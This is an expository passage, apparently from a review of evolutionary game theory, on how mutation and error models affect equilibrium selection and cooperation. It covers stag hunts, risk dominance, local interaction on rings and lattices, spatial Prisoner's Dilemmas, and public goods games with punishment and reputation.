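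In a smaller group of 11 players with μ = 0.01, at least four players mutate together about once in 320,000 periods, and at least six do so about once in 2.3 billion. The group would therefore hunt stag in roughly one period in 7,000.

### Which equilibrium takes more mutations to leave

In a game with two strategies and two strict equilibria, the risk-dominant strategy is the one that does better against an opponent who is equally likely to use either. Here that is hunting hare, which yields 5 on average against such an opponent, while hunting stag yields 4. The risk-dominant strategy is a best response even when slightly fewer than half of the others use it, so it takes fewer mutations to establish than to remove. Mailath and colleagues prove that in large populations only the risk-dominant equilibrium survives.

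With R = 1 and P = 0, the expected payoff against an opponent who is equally likely to cooperate or defect is (1 + S)/2 for cooperation and T/2 for defection. Cooperation is therefore risk-dominant in a Stag Hunt when T is below 1 + S. If T = 0.5 and S = −0.2, for example, cooperating is the best response once 29 per cent of opponents cooperate. Best response alone would never introduce cooperation into a population of 101 defectors, but rare mutations can establish it there. This would take about 29 mutations, and returning to defection would take about 71.

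Peyton Young reached the same conclusion in 1993 with a different model (Weidenholzer 2010, *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*). Young modeled interactions between people in different roles, such as buyers and sellers. In each period, one player is drawn at random for each role. These players see a random sample of recent games and respond to it, occasionally making a mistake. In games with two strategies, the population settles on the risk-dominant convention in the long run.

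### When mutation is rarer in good times

The argument so far assumes that players mutate at the same rate in every state. Bergin and Lipman argue that this is hard to defend if mutation stands for experimentation. Players have little reason to experiment when everyone hunts stag, because each already earns 8, the highest payoff in the game. They may experiment when everyone hunts hare, hoping to reach the better equilibrium.

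They therefore let the mutation rate be μ when hunting hares is the best response and μᵃ when hunting stags is, where a is a constant. If a is greater than 1, mutation is rarer near the better equilibrium. Leaving universal stag hunting still takes about 40 mutations, but its probability is now proportional to μ⁴⁰ᵃ. When a is above 3/2, this is smaller than μ⁶⁰, the corresponding term for leaving universal hare hunting, and the prediction reverses. For example, if hare hunters mutate once in 100 revisions, stag hunters would have to mutate less than once in 1,000 for the prediction to reverse.

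The effect of unequal mutation rates also depends on how the difference between them changes as mutation becomes rarer. Suppose stag hunters always mutate a tenth as often as hare hunters. The two equilibria are then about equally hard to leave when μ = 0.01. At somewhat higher values of μ the population spends most of its time hunting stag, and at lower values it spends most of its time hunting hare. In the limit as μ goes to zero, only the number of mutations needed to leave each equilibrium matters, so Bergin and Lipman find that constant multiples of the mutation rate do not change which equilibrium is stochastically stable. For the reversal to survive in the limit, one rate must fall to zero faster than the other. At a fixed positive mutation rate, however, a constant multiple can matter a great deal.

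Their general theorem covers any finite population, any number of strategies and almost any update rule. For any long-run pattern that is possible without mutation, mutation rates can be chosen so that the population's long-run behaviour approaches that pattern as the rates all go to zero. In the example, the possible patterns are that everyone keeps hunting stag, everyone keeps hunting hare, or the population has some probability of being in each of these two states.

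The theorem makes three assumptions about mutation:

- As the mutation rates go to zero, the process smoothly approaches the one without mutation.
- When all the rates are positive, the population can eventually get from any state to any other.
- The rate in one state affects only the population's moves out of that state.

Consider a population with two equilibria, universal stag hunting and universal hare hunting. If it leaves the first with probability u per period and the second with probability v, it spends a share v/(u + v) of its time hunting stag. A modeller can make this share anything from 0 to 1 by choosing how quickly mutation becomes rare in each state. To get a share strictly between 0 and 1, the modeller makes one state's mutation rate a constant multiple of a power of the other's, choosing the power so that u and v shrink at the same rate and the constant to set their ratio.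 But no choice of vanishing mutation rates can sustain a pattern that the update rule itself breaks up, such as a permanent even split between stag and hare hunters.

Bergin and Lipman treat the idea that mutation is rarer when payoffs are high as only one possibility. Players might just as well make more errors in complicated situations, or experiment less in familiar ones. They conclude that a prediction based on rare mutations needs an explicit account of why players mutate.

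### Errors that depend on what they cost

Blume (1994), in *How Noise Matters*, studies a broad class of error models in which the probability of an error can depend on how much payoff it loses. Let D be the payoff to hunting hare minus the payoff to hunting stag in the current state. Blume assumes that

ln(probability of choosing hare / probability of choosing stag) = g(D)/k,

where k is the amount of noise and g is a function that never falls as D rises. The logit rule is the case g(D) = D. Errors at a constant rate also fit, with a g that depends only on whether D is positive or negative.

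The result depends on symmetry, meaning that g(−D) = −g(D). An error that loses the player 2 points is then equally likely whether the player wrongly chooses stag or wrongly chooses hare. Blume proves that under every symmetric rule of this kind, a large well-mixed population ends up at the risk-dominant equilibrium as the noise goes to zero. For every rule that is not symmetric, there is a game with two strict equilibria in which the population ends up at the equilibrium that is not risk-dominant.

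In the example, D = 10p − 4 when a share p of opponents hunt hare, so D rises from −4 when everyone hunts stag to 6 when everyone hunts hare. Each state in which hunting hare is worse by some amount has a matching state in which it is better by the same amount, and under a symmetric rule the two cancel. The states in which hunting hare is better by between 4 and 6 points have no match, so the overall effect favours hares.

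If players revise one at a time, the logit rule also gives the exact ratio of the time the population spends with everyone hunting hare to the time it spends with everyone hunting stag. The natural logarithm of this ratio is 1/k times the sum of D over the possible numbers of opposing hare hunters, from 0 to 100. That sum is 101, so at k = 1 universal hare hunting is about 10⁴⁴ times as common as universal stag hunting.

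Under the logit rule, errors are more common at the better equilibrium. A player who wrongly hunts hare among stag hunters earns 4 instead of 8, and at k = 1 this error occurs in 1.8 per cent of revisions. A player who wrongly hunts stag among hare hunters earns 0 instead of 6, and this error occurs in 0.25 per cent. Bergin and Lipman's reversal needs errors to be rarer at the better equilibrium. Their stag hunters mutate rarely because they earn a lot, whereas logit players err rarely when they would lose a lot by it. The disagreement is therefore about whether errors depend more on the level of a player's payoff or on the loss from switching. Win-stay-lose-shift players respond to the level, since they keep any strategy that meets their aspiration.

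Blume shows that the result still holds when some players are noisier than others, provided that each player's errors are symmetric, and when one strategy's users revise more often than the other's. It also holds when players err because they misjudge payoffs, as long as large misjudgements in one direction don't become vastly more common than those in the other as the noise shrinks. Blume constructs a case in which they do, and the population ends up at the equilibrium that is not risk-dominant, even though the misjudgements average zero.

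The two most common error models can lead to different long-run outcomes when payoffs are nonlinear. For example, joining a messaging service might give a payoff of 7p² − 2, which rises with the share p of people who have joined, while staying out gives 0. Joining is then the best response only when more than 53 per cent have joined. With a constant error rate, it takes more mutations to establish the service than to abandon it, so in the long run people stay out. Under the logit rule, the size of the payoffs also matters. Leaving when everyone has joined lowers a person's payoff by 5, while joining when nobody has lowers it by only 2. The average of 7p² − 2 over all values of p is positive, so in the long run people join.

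Nax and Newton (2021), in *Deep and shallow thinking in the long run*, ask whether the result depends on players being short-sighted. A best responder assumes that the others will repeat their last choices. A more sophisticated player might assume that the others are best responders and reply to their next choices, and a still more sophisticated one might reply to players who reason that way. Nax and Newton allow any depth of reasoning, and let it differ between players and change over time. They require only that errors do not become more likely as the payoff lost increases, and they cite experiments that support this. With a suitable generalisation of risk dominance to larger games, they find that the long-run outcome is the same at every depth, although short-run behaviour can differ a lot. Adding players who choose entirely at random can leave several outcomes stable.

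### A useless third strategy

The list of strategies can affect the count, as can the mutation rates. Weidenholzer explains an argument by Kim and Wong with the following game. Two players who both choose A earn 3 each, and two who both choose B earn 4 each. If one chooses A and the other chooses B, the A-player earns 2 and the B-player earns 0. A is risk-dominant, so rare mutations favour it.

Suppose the game also has a strategy C. An A-player who meets a C-player loses 2W, a B-player who meets one loses W, and a C-player always loses 3W, where W is a large number. Let W = 300, and let one player in a population of 101 A-players mutate to C. The remaining A-players now average (99 × 3 − 600)/100 = −3.03, but would get −3 by switching to B. If they revise before the mutant goes back to A, they all switch to B, and then the mutant does too. B is now stochastically stable, because one mutation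 is enough to reach the all-B equilibrium and many are needed to leave it.

Best responders never choose C, and almost nobody plays it in the long run. It affects the outcome only because mutants occasionally try it. Under innovative rules, by contrast, dominated strategies survive because players switch to them from strategies that are doing even worse.

### Copying with mutation

Replacing best response with imitation can change which equilibrium survives. *Efficient equilibrium selection in evolutionary games with random matching* (Robson and Vega-Redondo, 1996) studies players who meet random opponents and then adjust according to how well each strategy performed on average. As mutation becomes rare, this population ends up at the equilibrium with the highest payoff, even when that equilibrium is not risk-dominant.

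In a simple version of the stag hunt with 100 players, the players form 50 random pairs each period and play once, and then everyone adopts the strategy that earned more on average. Suppose everyone hunts hare and earns 6, and then two players switch to stag by mutation. If they happen to be paired with each other, they both earn 8, so stag has the higher average and everyone copies it.

Switching back to hare takes many more mutations. A hare hunter earns 4 when paired with a stag hunter and 6 when paired with another hare hunter, while most stag hunters still earn 8. Hare hunters can earn more on average only if enough stag hunters meet them and earn nothing. Even if every mutant meets a stag hunter, this takes 34 mutations. Since two mutations are far more likely than 34, the population spends nearly all its time hunting stag.

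The success of the two stag hunters doesn't show that any one hare hunter would gain by copying them. A hare hunter who switched alone would probably meet another hare hunter and earn nothing, so a best responder keeps hunting hare. Copiers overlook this risk, and in this game they all end up better off as a result.

Imitation alone does not produce the result. Weidenholzer notes that the original process in Mailath and colleagues' model is also a form of imitation, because players adopt the strategy that earned more on average. But in that model, each player's payoff is calculated as if everyone had played everyone else. Two stag hunters among 99 hare hunters would each average 0.08, and nobody would copy them. Mutation is rare in both models, as *Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching of Players* points out, yet they make opposite predictions. The difference comes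 from whether a few players can do well by meeting each other.

In *Muddling Through*, Binmore and Samuelson (1994) study "muddlers", who combine copying with an aspiration level. At each revision, a player compares their recent payoff, plus a random shock, with a fixed aspiration. If the total falls short, the player abandons their current strategy and usually copies a randomly chosen member of the population, with a small chance of mutating instead. Mutation is needed only to produce the first user of a missing strategy. After that, random shocks may lead others to abandon their strategies and copy the newcomer, so the population can drift out of an equilibrium without further mutations. In their model, muddlers sometimes end up at the equilibrium with the highest payoff and sometimes at the risk-dominant one, depending on how the probability of abandoning a strategy varies with its payoff.

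### How long the long run is

A long-run prediction is useful only if the population reaches the predicted state soon enough to matter. In the stag and hare example with 101 players and μ = 0.01, the probability that at least 40 players mutate in the same period is about 10⁻⁵². If a period lasted one second, the expected wait would be many times the age of the universe. Raising μ to 0.1 increases the probability to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is still negligible. The number of mutations needed grows in proportion to the population, so the expected wait is far longer in larger populations.

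Weidenholzer relates Mailath and colleagues' example of the QWERTY keyboard. Many people regard its layout as inefficient, but so many use it that individuals experimenting independently are very unlikely to replace it within any reasonable time. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, concludes that history largely determines what happens in a large population where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else.

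The random-pairs version of copying is much faster. With 100 players and μ = 0.01, exactly two players mutate in about 18 per cent of periods, and they meet each other with probability 1/99. A population of hare hunters therefore waits about 500 periods for the move to stags. Robson and Vega-Redondo likewise describe convergence in their model as relatively fast.

More frequent errors can also remove the wait in a well-mixed population of best responders. Under the logit dynamics, the share x of hare hunters follows

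dx/dt = 1/(1 + exp((4 − 10x)/k)) − x.

At k = 1, a population that starts out hunting stag comes to rest with about 2 per cent hunting hare. A fluctuation would have to carry this share past 33 per cent for hare hunting to spread further, which is extremely unlikely in a large population. When k is above about 1.45, the lower resting point no longer exists, so the share of hare hunters climbs steadily from zero. It passes one half after about 21 units of time at k = 1.5, or about 6 at k = 2. The equation does not include population size, so these times hardly depend on population size when the population is large.

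This requires a lot of noise. A player surrounded by stag hunters hunts hare by mistake in about 6 per cent of revisions at k = 1.45 and 12 per cent at k = 2. The population also never becomes uniform. At k = 2, it settles with about 6 per cent still hunting stag.

### Spreading around a ring

Ellison shows that even rare mutations can determine the outcome within a reasonable time if players interact with only a few neighbours. Suppose the players stand in a ring and each plays with the person on either side. Everyone hunts stag until two adjacent players mutate and hunt hare. Each now has one neighbour hunting hare and one hunting stag. The average payoff is (6 + 4)/2 = 5 from hunting hare and (0 + 8)/2 = 4 from hunting stag, so both keep hunting hare. The stag hunter on each side of the pair also has one neighbour of each kind, and switches to hare at the next revision. The next stag hunters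 along then switch for the same reason, and this continues until the whole ring hunts hare.

Even a single mutant can start the spread of hare hunting. The mutant's own best response is to go back to hunting stag, but both neighbours' best response is to hunt hare. If players revise at random times, one of the neighbours revises before the mutant two times in three. Each of the two adjacent hare hunters then has a neighbour who hunts hare, so hare remains the best response for both.

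Stag hunters cannot spread, because the player at the edge of any group of them has one neighbour of each kind and does better by switching to hares. A population can escape universal hare hunting only if mutations break up every pair of adjacent hare hunters, which takes at least 50 mutations in a ring of 101. Hunting hare is therefore stochastically stable here as well, but a population of stag hunters needs one mutation to switch to it instead of 40.

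How quickly hare hunting spreads depends on how often groups of hare hunters start and how fast they grow. If each player revises once per unit of time on average, successful groups start at a rate of 2μ/3 per player, and each gains about one player at each end per unit of time. In a large ring, the share still hunting stag after t units is roughly exp(−2μt²/3). With μ = 0.01, this share falls to one half after about 10 units, and with μ = 0.0001, after about 100. The time doesn't increase with the length of the ring, because a longer ring has more places where a group can start.

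The same argument applies to larger neighbourhoods, though the process is slower. If each player has n neighbours on either side, a risk-dominant strategy can spread from n adjacent users, and a group of n + 1 is sure to keep using it. Weidenholzer shows that universal use of this strategy is the only stochastically stable state if the population is larger than (n + 1)². A population of 101 satisfies this with up to nine neighbours on each side. The expected wait grows at most in proportion to 1/μⁿ as mutation becomes rare, so the exponent depends on neighbourhood size, not population size.

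The ring also makes the prediction less sensitive to the mutation rates, an argument Weidenholzer credits to Lee, Szeidl and Valentinyi. In a well-mixed population, Bergin and Lipman's exponent had to exceed only 3/2 to reverse the outcome. In a ring of 101 players with two neighbours each, one mutation can lead everyone to hunt hare, but leaving that state takes at least 50. The exponent would therefore have to be about 50, and higher in a longer ring. The general theorem still applies, since some mutation rates would reverse the outcome, but those rates would have to differ enormously.

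Weidenholzer finds that adding dominated strategies no longer overturns the outcome when the ring is large enough. In the example with strategies A, B and C, one mutant who plays C on the ring leads the two neighbours to switch to B. Players further away never meet the mutant. Once the mutant also switches to B, the group of B-players shrinks from its ends, because A is the better reply to one neighbour playing A and one playing B.

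### How much support a strategy needs to spread

Whether a strategy spreads by best response depends on the network as well as the game. A network's contagion threshold is the largest share of neighbours that a strategy can require and still spread from some finite group to an infinite population. On a line where everyone has two neighbours, the threshold is one half. Hunting hare spreads on this line because it requires only 40 per cent of a player's neighbours to hunt hare.

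No network in which each player has finitely many neighbours has a threshold above one half. Suppose that players adopt a strategy only when more than half of their neighbours use it, and never give it up. Each adoption then reduces the number of links between users and non-users, because more than half of the new user's links drop out of the count and fewer than half enter it. A finite group starts with finitely many such links, so the spread must stop. Hunting stag is a best response only when at least 60 per cent of a player's neighbours hunt stag, so it cannot spread without limit on these networks by best response alone.

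The threshold can be much lower than one half. On a square grid where each player has four neighbours, it is one quarter. A player just outside a rectangular block of hare hunters has only one neighbour in the block. That is 25 per cent of the player's neighbours, less than the 40 per cent that hunting hare requires, so nobody outside joins the block. The block's corner players each have two neighbours inside it, so they keep hunting hare.

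Mutation can restart the block's growth. If one player next to a side of the block switches to hares by mistake, the players on either side of the mutant along that edge now have two neighbours hunting hare, the mutant and one in the block. That is 50 per cent of their neighbours, so they switch, and then the players beyond them do too, until the whole row hunts hare. Each successful mutation can add a row to the block, and a larger block has longer sides on which the next mutation can happen.

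A sequence of single mutations like this is far quicker than several at once. If a change needs two simultaneous mutations, the expected wait is proportional to 1/μ². If the population can stay in the intermediate state after the first mutation, there are two separate waits, each proportional to 1/μ. At μ = 0.001, simultaneous mutations take on the order of a million periods, and successive ones take a few thousand. Weidenholzer repeats an illustration in which a mouse evolves into a bat by first growing a flap of skin. The change happens much faster if the animal with the flap can survive.

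### When players can choose whom they play

On the ring and the grid, a stag hunter beside a hare hunter can respond only by changing strategy, so hare hunting, the worse equilibrium, spreads. *Coordination and local interaction* (1998) reports the same outcome among people who played around a circle, while people in fixed groups settled on the better equilibrium.

The outcome can change if players can also move. Weidenholzer describes models in which players choose both a strategy and one of several locations. A stag hunter who meets hare hunters can leave for a place where others hunt stag. Places where people hunt hare empty out, and the population reaches the better equilibrium even though its members are still best responders. But if a lack of room prevents some players from moving to the location they prefer, they keep playing the risk-dominant strategy, and the two conventions can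 exist side by side.

In related models, players choose their partners directly and lose some payoff for each link. In two of the models that Weidenholzer reviews, the risk-dominant equilibrium survives when the loss per link is small, and the equilibrium with the highest payoff survives when it is large. In a third model, both equilibria are stochastically stable when the loss is large.

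## Simulations in which players copy, with and without mutation

In a well-mixed Prisoner's Dilemma, players who copy higher earners all end up defecting. In 1992 Nowak and May published simulations in which cooperators survived because each player played against only a few neighbours. Roca and colleagues call this result the prototypical example of network reciprocity, in which cooperators cluster and earn from one another.

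### How a cluster of cooperators grows

The model in *Spatial Games* (Nowak, 2006) has no mutation. Players occupy a square lattice, and each plays the eight players surrounding it. R is 1, S is 0, P is small enough to treat as 0, and T is between 1 and 2. In each round, players add up their eight payoffs, then all update at once under "imitate the best", including their own payoff in the comparison.

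Suppose T = 1.5 and a straight border separates a large area of cooperators from a large area of defectors. A defector on the border has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3 × 1.5 = 4.5. A cooperator on the border has five cooperating neighbours and earns 5. The highest payoff among the border defector's neighbours is 5, so it copies cooperation. The border cooperator has cooperating neighbours one row back who earn 8, so it keeps cooperating. The cooperators therefore advance by one row per round. A best responder in the border defector's place would keep defecting, because cooperating with three cooperators would earn only 3.

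Cooperators advance as long as 3T is less than 5, so the threshold is T = 5/3. Above it they stop advancing but don't retreat, because those at the border can still see players behind them who earn 8.

Cooperators spread only if they start in a group. A lone cooperator among defectors earns nothing and switches after one round. A three-by-three block of cooperators grows when T is below 5/3, and a two-by-two block when T is below 1.5. Mutation rarely produces even a two-by-two block. If μ = 0.01, four particular defectors all become cooperators in the same round with probability 0.005⁴, so on a lattice of 10,000 players such a block appears about once in 160,000 rounds.

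Nowak's simulations use 100 × 100 players and start from a random mixture, which usually contains some suitable clusters. At T = 1.55, cooperators end up in the majority, with a fixed network of defectors running between them. At T = 1.65, clusters of cooperators keep growing, colliding and breaking apart, and about 30 per cent of players cooperate at any time. At T = 1.7, only a few motionless clusters survive.

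### How much depends on the details

Setting S to 0 makes cooperation easier than in most Prisoner's Dilemmas, because a cooperator loses nothing by meeting a defector. If S is negative, a border cooperator earns 5 + 3S, and the cluster advances only if T is below 5/3 + S. At S = −0.5 the threshold is 1.17, so the cluster in the example would not advance.

The copying rule also affects how much a lattice helps cooperators. Roca and colleagues compared "imitate the best" with proportional imitation on the same lattice. The lattice stopped helping cooperators at about T = 1.7 under the first rule and at about 1.15 under the second. Under proportional imitation, each player looks at one random neighbour, so some players on the border of a cluster of cooperators switch while others don't, and the border becomes ragged. A defector who sticks out into the cluster may have five cooperating neighbours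 and earn 7.5. A cooperator who looks at that defector may copy defection, even if a cooperating neighbour on the other side earns 8.

Hauert (2002), in *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games*, also found that noisier copying gave results closer to those in a well-mixed population. When players copied with probabilities proportional to payoffs, and so sometimes copied someone who earned less, cooperators could hardly survive in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

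Researchers also disagreed about whether it matters if players revise their strategies simultaneously. Huberman and Glance reported that cooperation disappeared from one of these games when players revised one at a time instead of all together. Roca and colleagues repeated the comparison across all four types of game and found that timing seldom mattered. The results were almost identical under proportional imitation. Under "imitate the best", they differed mainly in Snowdrift games with a low S and with T above 5/3, close to the game that Huberman and Glance had chosen.

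### One mutant inside the cluster

Mutation can put a defector deep inside a cluster of cooperators, where copying cannot. Suppose again that T = 1.5, and that one player there mutates to defection. The mutant has eight cooperating neighbours and earns 12. Each of those neighbours earns only 7, so they all copy the mutant and the defectors form a three-by-three block.

The block then stops growing. Its centre earns 0, the players in the middle of its sides earn 4.5, and its corners, with five cooperating neighbours each, earn 7.5. All the cooperators around the block have a neighbour further out who earns 8, so they keep cooperating. The corners keep defecting because their cooperating neighbours earn at most 7, and the rest of the block keeps defecting because each player has a corner as a neighbour. Copying therefore doesn't remove any of the nine defectors that one mutation produced.

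Nowak gives the corresponding results for other values of T.

| T | What happens to a lone defector among cooperators |
|---|---|
| 1 to 1.2 | Alternates between one defector and nine |
| 1.2 to 1.4 | Repeats a cycle of one defector, nine and five |
| 1.4 to 1.6 | Grows to nine defectors and stops |
| Above 1.6 | Keeps spreading |

For T between 1.6 and 5/3, defectors advance from the corners of a large block while cooperators advance along its straight sides. In this range, a single mutant produces an intricate, constantly changing pattern in which about 30 per cent of players cooperate.

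At T = 1.5, the share of defectors rises by about 9μ/2 per round while blocks of defectors are still far apart. With μ = 0.001 and 10,000 cooperators, about five players per round become defectors by mutation and 40 by copying. If neighbouring blocks merge into a larger area with long straight sides, cooperators retake the middle of those sides, just as they advance along any straight border. The long-run level of cooperation therefore depends on whether mutation creates areas of defectors faster than cooperators can retake them.

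Clusters of cooperators also need space free of new mutants. A player's next strategy depends on the 25 players in the surrounding five-by-five square, who determine the payoffs that the player sees. If everyone cooperates and μ = 0.01, about 12 per cent of these squares contain a new defector after one round. At μ = 0.1, 72 per cent do, so few squares still contain only cooperators.

### When mutations are very rare

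A well-mixed population has no clusters for mutation to damage, and mutation can help cooperation there if the game has more than two strategies. Traulsen, Hauert and colleagues studied this in a public goods game in *Exploration dynamics in evolutionary games* (2009). Groups of five form at random from a population of 100. Each player can contribute 1, and contributions are multiplied by 3. A revising player compares payoffs with one other player and copies that player if the other earned more, or with probability 1/2 if they earned the same.

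If mutations are rare enough, each mutant's strategy either dies out or takes over before the next mutation happens. The population then nearly always has a single strategy, and the chance that each kind of mutant takes over determines how long each strategy lasts. This approximation requires the mutation rate μ to be far below one over the square of the population size, which is 0.0001 here.

With only cooperators and defectors, a defector can take over a population of cooperators but not the reverse, so everyone ends up defecting. The result changes if players can also stay out of the game for a fixed payoff of 1. Traulsen and colleagues call those who stay out loners. When everyone defects and earns 0, a loner does better and takes over. When everyone is a loner, a single cooperator has nobody to play with and also earns 1, so the number of cooperators changes only by chance. Half the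 time a second cooperator appears before the first disappears. The two can then earn 2 each when they meet, and cooperation takes over. Defectors then invade, and the cycle begins again. Leaving the loner state takes twice as many attempts as leaving either of the others, so the population spends half its time there and a quarter each in cooperation and defection.

Punishers contribute and also pay 0.3 to impose a fine of 1 on each defector in their group. If participation is compulsory, adding punishers does not change the long-run outcome. When everyone punishes and nobody defects, an ordinary cooperator earns the same as a punisher, so ordinary cooperators can take over by chance. Defectors then invade. Once everyone defects, a lone punisher does badly because it pays for many fines.

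If punishers and loners are both available, the population spends 94 per cent of its time in the punisher state and just under 2 per cent in each of the other three, according to formulas that Traulsen and colleagues derive. These shares do not depend on the size of the fine or the return on contributions, because players respond only to who earned more. The population can escape from defection through the loner state, and half the time it moves from there to punishment. Punishment then lasts a long time, because a single ordinary cooperator has only a 1 in 100 chance of taking over a population of 100 punishers.

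### When mutations are common

Frequent mutation can support cooperation even when participation is compulsory, provided that some players punish. A contributor pays 1 and gets back 3/5 of it, so defecting saves 0.4. If a share p of the population are punishers, a defector expects to meet 4p of them in a group and pay 4p in fines. Defection is therefore unprofitable when more than 10 per cent of the population are punishers. With three strategies, mutation alone keeps each one's share at μ/3 or more, so punishers always exceed 10 per cent when μ is above 0.3.

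Ordinary cooperators benefit the most, because punishers deter defectors and only the punishers lose payoff by punishing. In a large population, the model's equation gives 76 per cent cooperators at μ = 0.3, 58 per cent at μ = 0.5 and 36 per cent at μ = 0.9. The last figure is close to the one third that random choice would produce, so at that rate players choose mostly at random.

Around μ = 0.2, the population has two stable states, one with mostly cooperators and one with mostly defectors. At much lower mutation rates, only the defecting state is stable. Without punishers, defectors stay in the majority at every mutation rate. At μ = 0.2, about 11 per cent of players cooperate, and random draws alone would account for 10. Foster, Knight and Krapohl's limit of one half on cooperation applies when there are no punishers and every defector earns more than every cooperator. Punishment reverses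 this ranking, which allows cooperation to exceed one half.

Mutation rates of 0.2 or more would be unrealistically high for genes. Traulsen and colleagues justify them by treating mutation as a rough approximation of everything people do besides copying, including experimenting, acting on emotion and trying to outguess others. Experiments are needed to test whether people change strategy at random this often.

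Kaiping, Sluckin and Cox (2015), in *Structured populations facilitate cooperation in policed Public Goods Games*, found a similar pattern in groups of ten with a noisier copying rule. Defection prevailed at low and medium mutation rates. At high rates, cooperators made up as much as half of the group, and as μ approached 1, each of the three strategies approached one third. At medium rates, the equation for a large population had a stable cooperative state, but mutation had less effect in a group of ten, which still spent most of its time with everyone defecting.

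Kaiping and colleagues then linked 20 such groups by letting players occasionally compare payoffs with someone from another group. Within a group, a defector earns 1 more than a cooperator. But a cooperator from a fully cooperating group earns 2, while a defector from a fully defecting group earns nothing. When these two are compared, cooperation wins 88 per cent of the time. At a mutation rate of 0.06, where an isolated group mostly defects, a moderate number of comparisons between groups made cooperators and especially punishers much more common. The differences between groups came from mutation, and copying across groups spread the more successful strategies. With too many comparisons between groups, the groups became alike and cooperation declined again.

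All of these results depend on which strategies mutation produces. In *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2012) replaced equally likely mutations with other plausible patterns, and cooperation fell both in models of punishment and in models of reciprocity in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The calculation for the public goods game suggests one reason. If only one random draw in ten produced a punisher, instead of one in three, mutation alone could never keep punishers above the 10 per cent needed to deter defectors.

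### Cycles in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

When the same two players meet many times, they can respond to each other's past behaviour. A player using tit-for-tat cooperates first and then repeats the partner's last move. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Toupo, Rand and Strogatz, 2014) models a large well-mixed population in which players use tit-for-tat, always cooperate or always defect. The payoffs are R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1, and tit-for-tat players lose a small amount c for keeping track of their partners.

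This small loss is enough to destroy cooperation under copying alone. Among tit-for-tat players, those who always cooperate earn c more and gradually replace them. Defectors then exploit the unconditional cooperators and take over. If a share y of the population plays tit-for-tat and the rest defect, tit-for-tat players earn 1 − c + 2y on average and defectors earn 1, so tit-for-tat can beat defection only if y exceeds c/2. With c = 0.04 this threshold is only 2 per cent, but copying cannot restore tit-for-tat once its share has fallen below it.

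Mutation can keep the cycle going, so that tit-for-tat replaces defection and the sequence repeats. If each strategy can mutate into the others, mutation directly replenishes tit-for-tat. Toupo and colleagues also found lasting cycles when only one strategy could mutate, and only into one other, whichever pair they chose. In one example, defectors mutate only into unconditional cooperators, at a rate of 0.08 with c = 0.04. This slows the growth of defection, and defectors are rare in the resulting cycle except in short bursts.

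An arbitrarily small mutation rate can sustain cycles if c is also small enough. However, even when a cycle exists, a population that already defects may not reach it. In the example with a mutation rate of 0.08, a state in which almost everyone defects is also stable, so the outcome depends on the starting mix of strategies.

Too much mutation ends the cycles. If tit-for-tat players mutate into unconditional cooperators, the formulas show that cooperation cannot last at mutation rates above about 0.14, even when c is zero. Above that rate, mutation produces unconditional cooperators for defectors to exploit faster than tit-for-tat can spread.

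Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005) had earlier studied the same three strategies in finite populations, where chance also matters. According to Toupo and colleagues, the population went through the same cycle but spent nearly all its time close to universal tit-for-tat, even though universal defection was a strict equilibrium and universal tit-for-tat was not.

### Punishment on a lattice

Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues (2010), in *Defector-accelerated cooperativeness and punishment in public goods games with mutations*, study punishment on a lattice, where clusters again affect the outcome. Each player has four neighbours and belongs to five overlapping groups of five. Each player either contributes or doesn't, and either punishes defectors or doesn't. Players copy by the Fermi rule, and contributions are multiplied by 3.5.

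Without mutation, ordinary cooperators die out, because on this lattice they need a multiplier above 3.74 to survive against defectors. Punishing cooperators can beat defectors if the fine is large enough. The two kinds of cooperator form separate clusters, so ordinary cooperators can't rely on punishing cooperators for protection as they do in a well-mixed population. Defectors eliminate the ordinary cooperators, and punishing cooperators then eliminate the defectors.

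Mutation rates up to about 0.001 hardly changed this outcome. At rates from about 0.01, the share of defectors rose quickly to nearly the whole population, because mutation kept breaking up the clusters and mixing the strategies. When μ was close to 1, all four strategies were equally common. Raising the fine allowed punishers to withstand more mutation, but a high enough rate always let defectors spread. Punishers thus decline on a lattice at a mutation rate far below the one at which they begin to support cooperation in Traulsen and colleagues' population.

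In simulations by Helbing and colleagues, very rare mutation made the winning strategy take over much sooner without changing which strategy won. They started a lattice of 1,600 × 1,600 players with 60 per cent punishing cooperators, 40 per cent ordinary cooperators and no defectors. With nobody to punish, both strategies earned the same, and their clusters changed only very slowly. With a mutation rate of one in a million, or two to three mutations per round on the whole lattice, punishers took over quickly. When a mutant defector appeared among ordinary cooperators, defection spread, and neighbouring punishers then spread into the area the defectors had taken.

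### Reputation

Feng, Han and colleagues (2024) combined copying and mutation with reputation. A player's reputation starts at 0, rises by a fixed step after each round of cooperation and falls by the same step after each defection, but stays between 0 and 2. Players copy by the Fermi rule, comparing payoff multiplied by reputation, so a reliable cooperator is more likely to be copied than a defector with the same positive payoff. Players also mutate at rate m. The simulations used 10,000 players on lattices, on networks with some random long-distance links, and on networks where a few players have very many links.

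In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Feng and colleagues set T = 1 + r and S = −r. Without mutation, cooperators died out on all three kinds of network when r was high. With mutation at m = 0.2, they survived at every r. Random choice keeps at least 10 per cent of players cooperating, but the final share of cooperators was always higher than Feng and colleagues would expect from mutation alone. Cooperation fell at first and then recovered, which suggests that the surviving cooperators were forming clusters and growing in number. Mutation kept supplying cooperators, and copying spread cooperation where they did well.

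Above m = 0.2, reputation had much less influence, and the share of cooperators moved towards one half for all values of r. At m = 0.4, about 40 per cent of players cooperated even at r = 1, but cooperation in the mildest dilemmas was lower than at smaller values of m.

Faster changes in reputation helped cooperation when r was low and hurt it when r was above 0.5. Feng and colleagues attribute the harm to players losing their reputations too quickly. Multiplying payoffs by reputation may also contribute, because a good reputation makes losses larger. At r = 0.7, a cooperator with one cooperating and three defecting neighbours gets a payoff of 1 − 2.1 = −1.1. With a reputation of 2, its score is −2.2, so other players are less likely to copy it than a defector with no reputation and a score of 0.

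In Snowdrift games, mutation consistently reduced cooperation. Copying with reputation but without mutation led everyone to cooperate when the dilemma was mild, whereas with mutation at m = 0.2 the share of cooperators never exceeded 80 per cent. Copying already sustained cooperation, so mutation could add little, and random choice kept turning some cooperators into defectors.

### When the mutation rate changes

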